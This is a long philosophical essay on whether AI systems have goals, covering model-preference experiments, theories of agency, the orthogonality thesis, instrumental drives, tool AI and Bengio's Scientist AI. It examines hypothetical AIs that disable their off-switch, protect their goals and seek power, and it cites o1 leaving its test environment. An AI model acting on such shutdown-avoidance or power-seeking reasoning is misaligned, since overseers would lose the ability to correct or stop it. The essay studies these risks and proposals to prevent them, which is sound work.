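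In the results for leisure questions, a model may choose the ideal answers simply because they are, by design, close to what it writes anyway. That is a real tendency, and Barandiaran and Almendros allow that habits can supply norms. But a habit in their sense grows stronger with use, whereas answering a leisure question does not change a model's connections.

These experiments provide good evidence that the models have stable tendencies to choose some tasks over others, which is how Wang and colleagues define a preference. They do not test whether the models feel anything. The models also give up very little when they choose, since a model that picks the longer list to sort does not lose time it could have spent on something else.

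### Does a preferred outcome make a model try harder?

People usually try harder to get things they want. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether this is true of language models.

They first had seven models choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies, and used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings were very consistent, predicting on average 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had kept back for testing.

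The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked the outcome highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other. A panel of three other models compared the two entries without being told which was which.

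The researchers also tested whether anything else in a prompt could change the quality of the work.

| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong appeal to do well against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) against "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
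| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The models could do better work when urged to in the prompt, but promising them an outcome they had ranked highly made no detectable difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes work as incentives for the models.

This closely resembles the grip-force study, in which the patients squeezed harder when told to but not when offered more money. Their skin still responded to the money, but nobody measured anything comparable in the models, so the outcomes the models ranked highly may not have had even that much emotional significance for them.

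Someone who thinks the models have preferences could object that training may have taught them to do every job equally well regardless, just as a good surgeon does not operate more carefully on people she likes. The objection is fair, but a simple appeal improved the models' work, so they were evidently not doing their best on every job. This weakens the comparison with a good surgeon, who should not need a reminder to try.

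The models might also have treated the sponsor as fictional. But they did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so the promised outcome could affect what they wrote. The researchers chose these harms because companies probably train models to avoid them, and they removed outright refusals before comparing the entries. Something like an aversion to harm may therefore influence a model's behaviour more than the rankings do. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

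### Waiting for a prompt

A chatbot does nothing until someone addresses it, which makes it seem similar to the patients with auto-activation deficit. Both can do difficult work on request but may do very little otherwise.

But the patients are alive between requests. The retired police officer still needed food during the day he went without it, and some process that should have led him to ask for a meal failed. Between requests, a language model is a stored set of numbers, and no computation is running that could fail to start an action.

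The patients had also lost a drive they once had, like the professor who used to start work at three in the morning, whereas a model has not lost anything. When someone gets a patient started, the effect soon wears off, but an AI agent can work for hours on a single request.

An engineer could end a model's passivity in a few minutes by setting a timer to send it a new prompt every hour. The timer would change nothing in the model itself, whereas KD needed a drug that acted on his own motivation. Whether a model waits for prompts or acts on a timer is therefore weak evidence about whether it has goals.

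List compares a system waiting for a prompt to a hibernating animal whose agency is temporarily dormant. The comparison is a little generous to the system, since the animal wakes without anyone giving it a task, but it shows that an agent need not be active all the time.

Wang and colleagues came closer to letting models act on their own. They gave each model 20 sessions of "free time", with access to the web and a computer, and told it to do whatever it liked. But a prompt still started each session, so the study could show what a model does when allowed to do anything, but not whether it would do anything without being asked.

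In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) uses the term "activation problem" for the problem of deciding whether to act at all. Suppose an assistant receives a critical warning from a person's work, messages about a school event and an alert that the person has not moved for hours. It must decide which of these justifies interrupting them. If the school messages were instead about a child on the way to hospital, the order of priority should change. The assistant cannot work out what matters most from a list of its tools and abilities.

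Simon's scheduler was meant to solve much the same problem, and a solution here would have the same limitation. An assistant that interrupted at exactly the right moments would still be looking after the user's job and child. Its initiative would not show that it had any concerns of its own.

### The argument from human-set goals

Many people think that the systems in such experiments have no goals of their own because people supply the goals. A person sets the final goal, such as booking a holiday, and the system works out smaller goals, such as finding a flight. In their view, the smaller goals have no purpose apart from the final one, which belongs to the person.

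Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. He argues that AI systems get their intentions from outside and behave deterministically except where developers have deliberately added randomness. He therefore regards them as complex tools, and worries that calling them agents diverts attention from the companies that build and use them.

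Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, defends a similar view in an article that Mint published in September 2026. He writes that AI agents "do not have innate preferences or underlying motivations" and that they pursue goals set by humans. He also criticises Anthropic for training its Claude models on a document that discusses whether Claude might have interests that deserve moral consideration. When Claude talks about its feelings or interests, he says, it is repeating what Anthropic put into its training. In his view, anyone who studies a model's revealed preferences for signs of consciousness will find only what people trained into it.

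Suleyman is right that a model's statements about itself are poor evidence when its training included the answers. But a preference produced by training can still be real. A child who learns at home to value honesty may really value it, and an observer could check by watching what the child does when a lie would be convenient.

The claim that people set the goals is also ambiguous. A user who asks a model to book a holiday sets that goal deliberately, but nobody decided that models should avoid professional tasks in real estate or that GPT-4o should value Japanese lives more than American ones. Those tendencies resulted from training that people designed. If such a tendency guided what a model did across many tasks, it would be misleading to say that its users or trainers had set that goal.

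The claim about smaller goals proves less than it seems to. A courier who runs low on petrol while delivering someone else's parcel has the goal of finding a petrol station. That goal explains why she turns off the motorway, even though she would not have that goal without the parcel. Likewise, finding a flight can be a real goal for an AI agent in Smith's sense. The critic would do better to conclude that such a goal is not the agent's own, but must then explain what makes a final goal one's own.

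The fact that a system's goals come from outside cannot fully explain why they are not its own, because people's first desires also come from outside. But the critic can point to the motives behind a goal. A courier takes on the goal of delivering a parcel because she already wants to be paid or likes her employer, and she could refuse. If a language model has no such motives behind its task, it is more like the courier's van than the courier.

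A model tends to do what users ask and to refuse certain requests. This tendency lasts from one conversation to the next and explains why the model takes up some goals and not others, so it is a much better candidate for a goal of the model's own than any particular task is. But there is little evidence that it matters to the model the way pay matters to a courier. The model would also be no worse off if its developer trained a new version with the opposite tendency.

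In 2026 AI agents took actions that nobody had asked for. Fourie treats these as anecdotal evidence that the agents pursue unprogrammed goals as means to programmed ones. The actions show that an agent can choose means its users would never have approved, but not that it had a different final goal, just as a courier's speeding would not show that she had stopped trying to deliver the parcel.

### What the defenders of AI agency claim

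Chai and Railton accept much of what the critics say. They write that people mostly set the goals of AI agents "for now", and that the systems' freedom lies in forming smaller goals and carrying out plans. They also see little reason to think that present systems have conscious experiences. But they deny that agency as such depends on whether goals come from inside or outside.

One account describes agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees. An agent can represent its surroundings, direct its resources towards goals, estimate the value of possible actions, choose among them, plan and monitor itself, learn from the results, and do all this more or less independently. A sponge larva has a low profile, since it can swim towards light and find somewhere to settle but cannot plan. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room also has a low profile. An AI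 agent that plans a purchase and checks film reviews first scores much higher on planning than either.

This allows a comparison of two systems without first deciding which is an agent. Chai and Railton and Rehak could agree on every fact about a coding assistant and still disagree about whether to call it an agent. Rating high on the profile does not show that a system has goals of its own, because the second capacity covers any goal the system has or acquires, wherever it came from.

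List argues that an AI system could have free will if it acts on states that work like beliefs and desires, has more than one possible action, and controls its actions through those states. He does not claim that any existing system meets all three conditions.

He also answers the objection that computers are deterministic. Describing a system by its goals and beliefs leaves out nearly all its electronic detail. Many different electronic states fit the same description, and they may lead to different actions. At the level of goals, then, more than one action is possible, even if the exact electronic state permits only one. He thinks the same is true of people and their brain cells. This account of free will is controversial, but anyone who rejects it needs to explain why determinism would rule out agency in machines and not in people.

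Like Dennett, List asks whether we can explain a system well by treating it as an agent. But he takes success in doing so as evidence of agency, rather than as what makes something an agent. He excludes thermostats and chess computers because simpler explanations work for them. If an AI system became so complex that no other kind of explanation was practical, he would consider it an agent, as he does people.

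According to List, a state controls an action only if the system would act differently without that state and would act the same way when it has the state in similar circumstances. An instruction to repair a program seems to produce such a state, since a model given another instruction does something else. The rankings that Zhou and Ackerman measured do not seem to control how well a model works, because changing the promised outcome did not change the quality of the work, but they may still control which options the model picks. List's test therefore supports the existence of goals that come from the prompt better than it supports a hidden set of motives behind them.

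Other accounts focus more on who is answerable for a system. Ferreira says that an agent must perceive its situation, hold intentions, weigh what matters, respect constraints and learn from feedback. He calls an agent delegated if it acts for someone who gave it authority and can take that authority back, and autonomous if it acts for nobody, even if its goals came from outside. His example of an autonomous agent is a program that plays games against itself. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it makes autonomy depend on an agent's relation to other people, so a program could become autonomous without any change in its goals.

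Fourie sorts agency by whether it is legal or moral, individual or collective, and human or non-human. A company is already a legal agent, although it has no mind apart from those of its members. He argues that the law might one day treat an AI system as an agent too, without anyone having to decide whether it is morally responsible.

Suppose a developer has asked an AI coding assistant to repair a program. These accounts describe it quite differently.

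| Account | Main test | The coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Rehak | Does it have its own intentions and make conscious decisions? | A tool |
| Chai and Railton | How much of each capacity does it have? | An agent with strong planning and little freedom over its final goal |
| List | Does treating it as a chooser explain it clearly better than anything else does? | Open |
| Ferreira | Does someone hold authority over what it does? | A delegated agent, if it has all five elements |
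| Fourie | Is its agency legal or moral, individual or collective, human or not? | A controversial candidate for individual, non-human agency |

None of the favourable answers requires the assistant to care whether the program works. The assistant would not count as an agent under the three biological conditions.

### Does it matter whether a model really wants anything?

Some people think this debate is pointless because a machine will do the same things whatever we call its states. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book warning against building superhuman AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider whether Stockfish, a very strong chess program, wants to win. They answer, "That's between you and your dictionary." A person playing against Stockfish should expect to lose whether or not we say it wants to win.

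An essay in The Hinternet, an online publication, claims that Yudkowsky and Soares predict that machines will develop malign intentions, then retreat to saying that it doesn't matter whether machines have intentions at all. According to the essay, much of their argument makes sense only if machines wake up in some way, and whether an AI wants things or becomes conscious affects what we should expect it to do.

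He is right that the word "want" can affect predictions. A person who badly wants to win at chess may practise at night, distract the opponent or cheat with a phone hidden in the bathroom. Stockfish only chooses moves, so someone who assumed it "wants" to win just as a person does would make many wrong predictions about its behaviour.

Zhou and Ackerman's rankings of outcomes predicted a language model's choices about 94 per cent of the time, but an outcome's rank was almost no help in predicting how well the model would work when promised that outcome. If the models had wanted those outcomes as people usually want things, the rankings should have predicted both. So whether a model wants something can be a factual question, rather than one a definition can settle, about whether its tendency to choose an outcome extends to working for it.

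Consciousness is a separate question. If two AI agents have exactly the same tendencies in every situation, including the tendency to resist being switched off, we should predict the same behaviour from both, even if only one of them feels anything. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning depends only on these tendencies, so the essay is wrong if it means that a machine must be conscious to be dangerous.

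Consciousness could still help predict what a system will do if, in practice, only conscious systems developed certain tendencies. For instance, a system might need to suffer before it would resist its owners for its own sake. This is possible, but it would need evidence about how such tendencies arise. Whether an agent is conscious would matter in any case to someone deciding whether it would be cruel to switch it off.

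## Can a highly intelligent system be built without goals?

Engineers train today's AI agents to finish tasks, so it is hard to find a very capable system that nobody has taught to pursue anything. Some researchers want to build one. They hope a machine could understand the world better than any person does and still not try to change it. Critics think such a machine would be less intelligent than one with goals, or would soon develop goals of its own.

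### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The orthogonality thesis, the best-known claim about intelligence and goals, settles less of this question than people often suppose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named it in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could therefore be far more intelligent than any person and have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate more digits of pi.

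The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal. An intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid, and could alter itself, might soon make itself less intelligent.

Bostrom's thesis relies heavily on his narrow definition of intelligence. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom can accept that, because the man might still be brilliant at planning, for example at scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays. Bostrom gives a similar answer to anyone who thinks that a fully rational being would see what is right and be moved by it. So Hume's theory of motivation supports the thesis, but the thesis doesn't depend on it.

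Bostrom illustrates the orthogonality thesis with a graph that has intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. Because every agent on the graph already has a goal, the thesis leaves open whether a system could be intelligent without one. It also doesn't imply that a system acquires a goal by becoming intelligent.

The thesis also doesn't specify which goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the modest claim about what is possible and then rely on a stronger one, which makes hostile AI look more probable than the argument warrants. This criticism is fair against anyone who moves straight from "a machine could have a terrible goal" to "it probably will". But Bostrom has a further argument about what an agent would do in pursuit of almost any goal.

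### Goals that come with almost any task

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. His favourite example is a chess-playing robot. It can't play chess if it is switched off, so a sufficiently capable robot would try to stop anyone from doing that. It would also try to get more computing power. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a post on his website, adds that it would want money for chess books and tutors. Bostrom calls such aims instrumental goals, because the agent values them only as means. He argues that several are useful for so many final goals that we should expect many intelligent agents to pursue them.

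A machine can have a reason to survive even if its only goal is to calculate digits of pi. Suppose it calculates a million digits a day and has 100 days to run, but there is a one in ten chance that its owner will permanently switch it off after the first day. This risk reduces its expected output by 9.9 million digits, while spending an hour disabling the switch would reduce it by only about 42,000. A machine that could make this comparison and act on it would disable the switch, even if it felt no fear and placed no value on its own existence.

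By the same reasoning, an agent has a motive to protect its final goal. In the lecture transcript *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) imagines an agent that loves books and an arsonist who suggests a change that would make it want to burn them. Accepting the change would be a disaster by the agent's current goals. Bostrom thinks that protecting the final goal can matter more than survival for software, since a program that has made an exact copy of itself loses little if someone deletes the original.

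Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives". Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge that the machine feels and might resist. He points out that most adults have good reason to fill in their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Instrumental reasons can be weak or strong, depending on what the agent must give up to act on them. If disabling the switch took the pi machine the whole 100 days, it would do better to carry on calculating. Even an agent with a modest final goal can have instrumental reasons to keep acting. Bostrom considers one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still become slightly more confident that it had succeeded by counting them again, and then by building better counting equipment. It would continue for as long as it had nothing better to do and didn't have to give up anything it cared about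 to keep checking.

The argument applies only to an agent that has a goal reaching some way into the future, can represent its own shutdown, and can do something about it. A real chess program does not meet these conditions. Müller and Cannon (2021) point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that it has no information about the world beyond the board, or even about what the pieces look like. However strong its play becomes, it will not represent the power switch. An AI agent that has read about power switches and can run commands on a computer comes much closer to meeting the conditions.

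Omohundro also doesn't explain where a first goal comes from. In his lecture, he defines an intelligent system as one that acts in the world to accomplish some goal. His conclusions all follow from the system having a goal, which he assumes at the start.

### Does power-seeking need a drive to dominate?

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think that people who fear power-hungry machines confuse intelligence with a human drive to dominate. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker wrote that being smart is different from wanting something, and that people who imagine machines bent on conquest are projecting the psychology of dominant males onto them. In a 2019 article, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from the survival instinct of evolved creatures, and that machines should lack it because nobody has bred them to compete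 for mates or territory.

Bostrom agrees with much of this. He expects an intelligent alien to care about food, injury and perhaps its reputation, because it would have evolved, but says an artificial mind need not care about any of these "even to the slightest degree". Pinker's remark that being smart is different from wanting something is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

The two sides disagree about whether a machine can take control without an urge to dominate. A company that diverts a river to cool its power station has no wish to dominate the farmers downstream, but they still lose their water. Pinker and LeCun's point about evolution is a good reply to the claim that machines will be ambitious or cruel, but it doesn't answer the argument about the pi machine, whose only goal was to calculate digits.

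LeCun gave a better reply to that argument in a 2019 online debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell likes to say that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so even a coffee-fetching robot has reason to stay switched on. LeCun answered that this reason disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Omohundro's own definition of a drive allows for such safeguards, since he describes a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

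Much of the dispute is therefore about engineering. LeCun expects designers to write adequate safeguards. Omohundro warns that a capable system will treat a barrier between it and its goal as another problem to solve, and Bostrom uses the example of a paperclip counter to show that a machine may not stop even when its goal has a natural stopping point. Neither side can win by appealing to the nature of intelligence. If LeCun is wrong, it will be because people specified machines' goals badly or because training produced goals that nobody had specified.

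### Are there two kinds of intelligence in the argument?

Müller and Cannon think the case for catastrophic risk contains a logical mistake. They set it out as an argument from two premises to the conclusion that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis.

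According to Müller and Cannon, the premises use "intelligence" in two different senses. A machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, the flexible kind people have. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An ordinary chess program is like the soldier. To think of seizing the electricity supply, it would have to look beyond the game, as the general looks beyond the battle. But they argue that a mind that can do that should also be able to ask whether winning at chess is worth so much.

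Müller and Cannon imagine an enormously improved version of AlphaGo, the Go program. People who fear such a machine suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but would not arrive at "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it would reach the first two thoughts but not the third.

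In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the machine could consider all these thoughts but would accept only those it found true. A more intelligent mind is less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If importance is judged by the machine's own standard, nothing is more important than winning at Go, and a superintelligent machine would recognize this.

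Häggström adds that a machine needs some standard for judging whether to change its goal, and the only one it has is its current goal. A machine whose goal is to produce paperclips will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, so it will nearly always keep that goal. His exception is a blackmail case in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the machine changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. The machine accepts because that produces more paperclips.

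This answers the charge of bad logic. The machine can reflect on a goal without having a reason to give it up, and it can use the general's breadth of view to serve a single end. Häggström concedes that his reply is less secure if there are objective moral truths that would move anyone who grasped them, which brings the dispute back to Nagel and Korsgaard.

Häggström's reply also assumes a machine with a single, clear final goal. People can criticise one of their aims because they have others to judge it by. Someone who had grown up wanting only to count sand might give it up after falling in love. Häggström puts such changes down to human confusion about what our final goals are, but people can have several concerns without being confused. Language models, whose choices do not fit one consistent ranking, may be more like people than like the paperclip machine in this respect. That makes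 their goals more open to change, which could be good or bad.

Towards the end of their paper, Müller and Cannon also ask whether a superintelligent machine could have no motivation at all, and whether such a machine would be dangerous. They leave both questions open.

### Tools that only advise

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that a machine without goals should be our default picture of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps. The program considers many routes, scores them by distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. In Karnofsky's view, the program has no reason to trick anyone, because it isn't trying to get the driver to take the route.

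In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen quotes Holden Karnofsky's definition of a tool AI. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would score highest on some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person to read. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, so they could build a very intelligent system without the part that acts.

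By Smith's test for desire, the map program lacks a goal about the driver. When the driver turns left instead of right, the program calculates a new route from the driver's current position. A state that worked like a desire would dispose it to get the driver back on the original route.

The separation is harder to maintain when the program has to choose what to show. In *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, an online exchange about Karnofsky's proposal, one participant imagines a medical program that chooses its report by predicting how the patient will react. It tells a patient that he will soon die in terrible pain, predicting that he will kill himself in horror, and counts this as a success because the disease is gone. The reply is that this program is an agent, and that a tool should work out the answer without considering how its presentation will affect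 the reader. That rule is sensible, but it means that putting a person between the machine and the world is not enough, because a program that chooses its words for their results is acting on the world through its reader.

Even honest advice from a tool might lead its user to make it an agent. *Tools want to become agents* supposes that someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve something with the resources they control. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be cleverer than anyone else available, so the best plan could well be to let it run the project. The tool could correctly recommend this without wanting it, and the person would then have to decide whether to follow the advice.

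Many people would follow a program's advice without checking it, because checking takes time. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the process. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, where no firm could wait for a person to approve each trade. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, goes further and claims that AIs become more driven as engineers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. That is a good reason not to treat o1 as a mere tool, but it is weaker evidence about tools in general, because OpenAI had trained o1 to solve problems.

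### Many services instead of one mind

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could consist of many separate services. One might design circuits, another translate contracts and a third test software. Each would have a limited task, budget and time to finish. Together they could do anything that a superintelligent agent could, including developing better services, but no part would have a lasting goal for the world.

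Limits like these weaken the instrumental argument where it is strongest. A translation service that finishes its task in four seconds gains nothing by still running next week. It does have a goal of sorts, a finished translation, so Drexler's proposal offers intelligence with small goals rather than none.

Whether the whole collection has a goal depends on what connects its parts. If people decide which services to use and for what, the larger purposes are theirs. If they add a service that sets long-term plans and gives orders to the others, they have built an agent out of tools, much as a company is an agent made of employees. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* argues that anyone who can build controllable systems from such parts could probably use the same methods to build dangerous agents. The post also quotes Drexler saying that he does not mean to disregard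 concerns about agents. His claim that people could get the benefits of superintelligence without building a superintelligent agent does not rule out somebody building one anyway.

### Scientist AI

The most detailed recent proposal comes from deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it or to please anyone. It would combine a world model, which proposes theories that might explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

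The system would keep several theories in play instead of betting on the likeliest one. In the standard Bayesian form of this idea, its answer is an average:

chance of harm = Σ (probability of each theory × chance of harm if that theory is true).

Suppose an AI agent is about to delete a set of old files, and people use the Scientist AI to estimate the chance of harm. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to the theory that the files are duplicates, in which case the chance of harm is 1 per cent, and 0.1 to the theory that they are the only copies, in which case it is 80 per cent. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 9 per cent. If people have set a limit of 5 per cent, the deletion does not go ahead. A system that relied only on the more probable theory would have allowed it.

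Checking the actions of other AIs in this way is one of three uses that Bengio and colleagues foresee, along with helping scientists and helping people build still more capable systems safely. In each case, people judge how much risk is acceptable.

Bengio and colleagues recognize that a system that only makes forecasts can still affect events. If it predicts that a candidate will win an election, the forecast may persuade voters. A forecaster rewarded for being right might therefore learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. To prevent this, they suggest asking the system what would happen in a world where it did not exist or had no influence. They would also use a fixed training objective that does not depend on the system's interactions with the real world. Training would then not reward the system for steering events, just as training on a fixed text does not reward a language model for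 steering a conversation.

They also claim that their system would become safer with more computing power. Its training objective has only one best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computing power should bring the system closer to it. An agent with a badly specified goal would instead get better at exploiting the mistake. This difference holds if training finds the best solution, but any actual system will stop short of it, and a network whose probabilities are nearly correct in every test might be far off elsewhere. The paper argues for a research plan and doesn't present a working system, so it cannot show how large these errors would be.

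### Thinking means choosing what to compute

Gwern's main objection would apply to such a system even if it worked as planned. He argues that a machine that can act will think better than one that can't, because thinking involves choices. A good reasoner must decide which parts of the evidence to examine and how long to spend on each. It also learns faster if it can choose its own data. For example, a program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will improve much sooner if it can request more photographs of cats.

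Choosing its own tests can greatly reduce the number a machine needs. Suppose it must find the melting point of a new material to within one degree, somewhere in a 1,000-degree range. If it chooses each temperature, it can halve the range with every test and finish in ten. With random temperatures, it will typically need well over a thousand.

Gwern also cites AlphaGo, which reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves and became superhuman only after it played against itself and found positions that no human game contained. He argues more generally that an agent can match any tool, because it can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, and can beat the tool whenever acting helps. The argument holds only if the agent learns when not to act. It also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so we learn little from it about how good a tool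 could be. Language models got much further by predicting a fixed collection of text than one would expect from AlphaGo's history, although their developers have since added reinforcement learning.

A simple case shows what a choice among computations is worth. A farmer can plant crop A, which will earn 10, or crop B, which will earn 16 if the soil suits it and 0 if it doesn't. The chances are equal, so B is worth 8 on average and the farmer should plant A. Now suppose that a machine could find out, by analysing old soil records, whether the soil suits B. Half the time it will discover that it does, and the farmer will plant B and earn 16. The other half, the farmer will plant A and earn 10. The average is now

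½ × 16 + ½ × 10 = 13.

The analysis raises the expected result from 10 to 13, so it is worth doing if doing it subtracts less than 3 from that result. Bostrom gives the general rule that the value of information is the expected result of the best decision with it minus that of the best decision without it.

The rule also shows when to stop thinking. If B could never earn more than 9, the farmer would plant A whatever the records showed, and the analysis would be worth nothing. If instead the analysis were right only three times in four, B would be worth 12 after a favourable report and 4 after an unfavourable one. The farmer would plant B in the first case and A in the second, earning 12 half the time and 10 the other half, or 11 on average. That is 1 more than the farmer would earn by planting A without the analysis, so the machine should spend no more than 1 on it.

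### Is a preference among computations a goal?

A machine that follows this rule prefers some calculations to others, and this preference guides what it does. Gwern seems right that a very intelligent system needs something like this. If any such preference counts as a goal, then intelligence requires goals.

A goal that only governs which calculations to run would be much smaller than the goals that worry Omohundro. A chess program constantly selects which lines of play to examine further, but it has never tried to acquire a faster processor, because its options include only lines of play. It ranks calculations without ranking states of the world outside the computer.

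The farmer's machine shows how little it would take to change that. Suppose the analysis costs 2, which leaves an expected 11. Then someone adds another option, treating the field with lime, which costs 4 and makes crop B certain to succeed, leaving 12. A machine that follows the same rule will now recommend liming the field instead of analysing it, and if it controls a tractor, it will lime the field itself. Renting more processors or persuading the farmer to hand over the accounts could enter the calculation in the same way.

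The farmer supplied the numbers 10, 16 and 0, so this machine still serves the farmer's goal. A Scientist AI would instead choose calculations by how much they improved the accuracy of its answers. But the same problem could arise if its options included actions in the world, because it could predict events more accurately by making them more predictable. Gwern mentions this danger for any machine that answers questions.

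So a preference among computations becomes a goal about the world when the system can also choose among actions in the world and ranks them by the same standard. Intelligence requires the preference but does not by itself give the system that choice of actions. Designers can withhold it, though the system then loses some of its advantage. Bengio and colleagues think that a system could design good experiments without being an agent, since it can calculate which result would be most informative and let people run the test. That would keep most of the advantage in the melting-point example, where a person could set the oven to whatever temperature the machine suggested. It would work less well for learning to control a robot's hand, which may take millions of small movements with no time for anyone to approve them.

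Training might still produce the wider preference without anyone having put it there, and Bengio and colleagues propose several precautions against this. Experimenters could look for the preference by giving a trained system opportunities that had never affected its score, such as idle processors it could claim or a forecast it could make come true. If the system kept taking them, even when this made its answers slower or worse, its preferences would no longer be only about what to compute.
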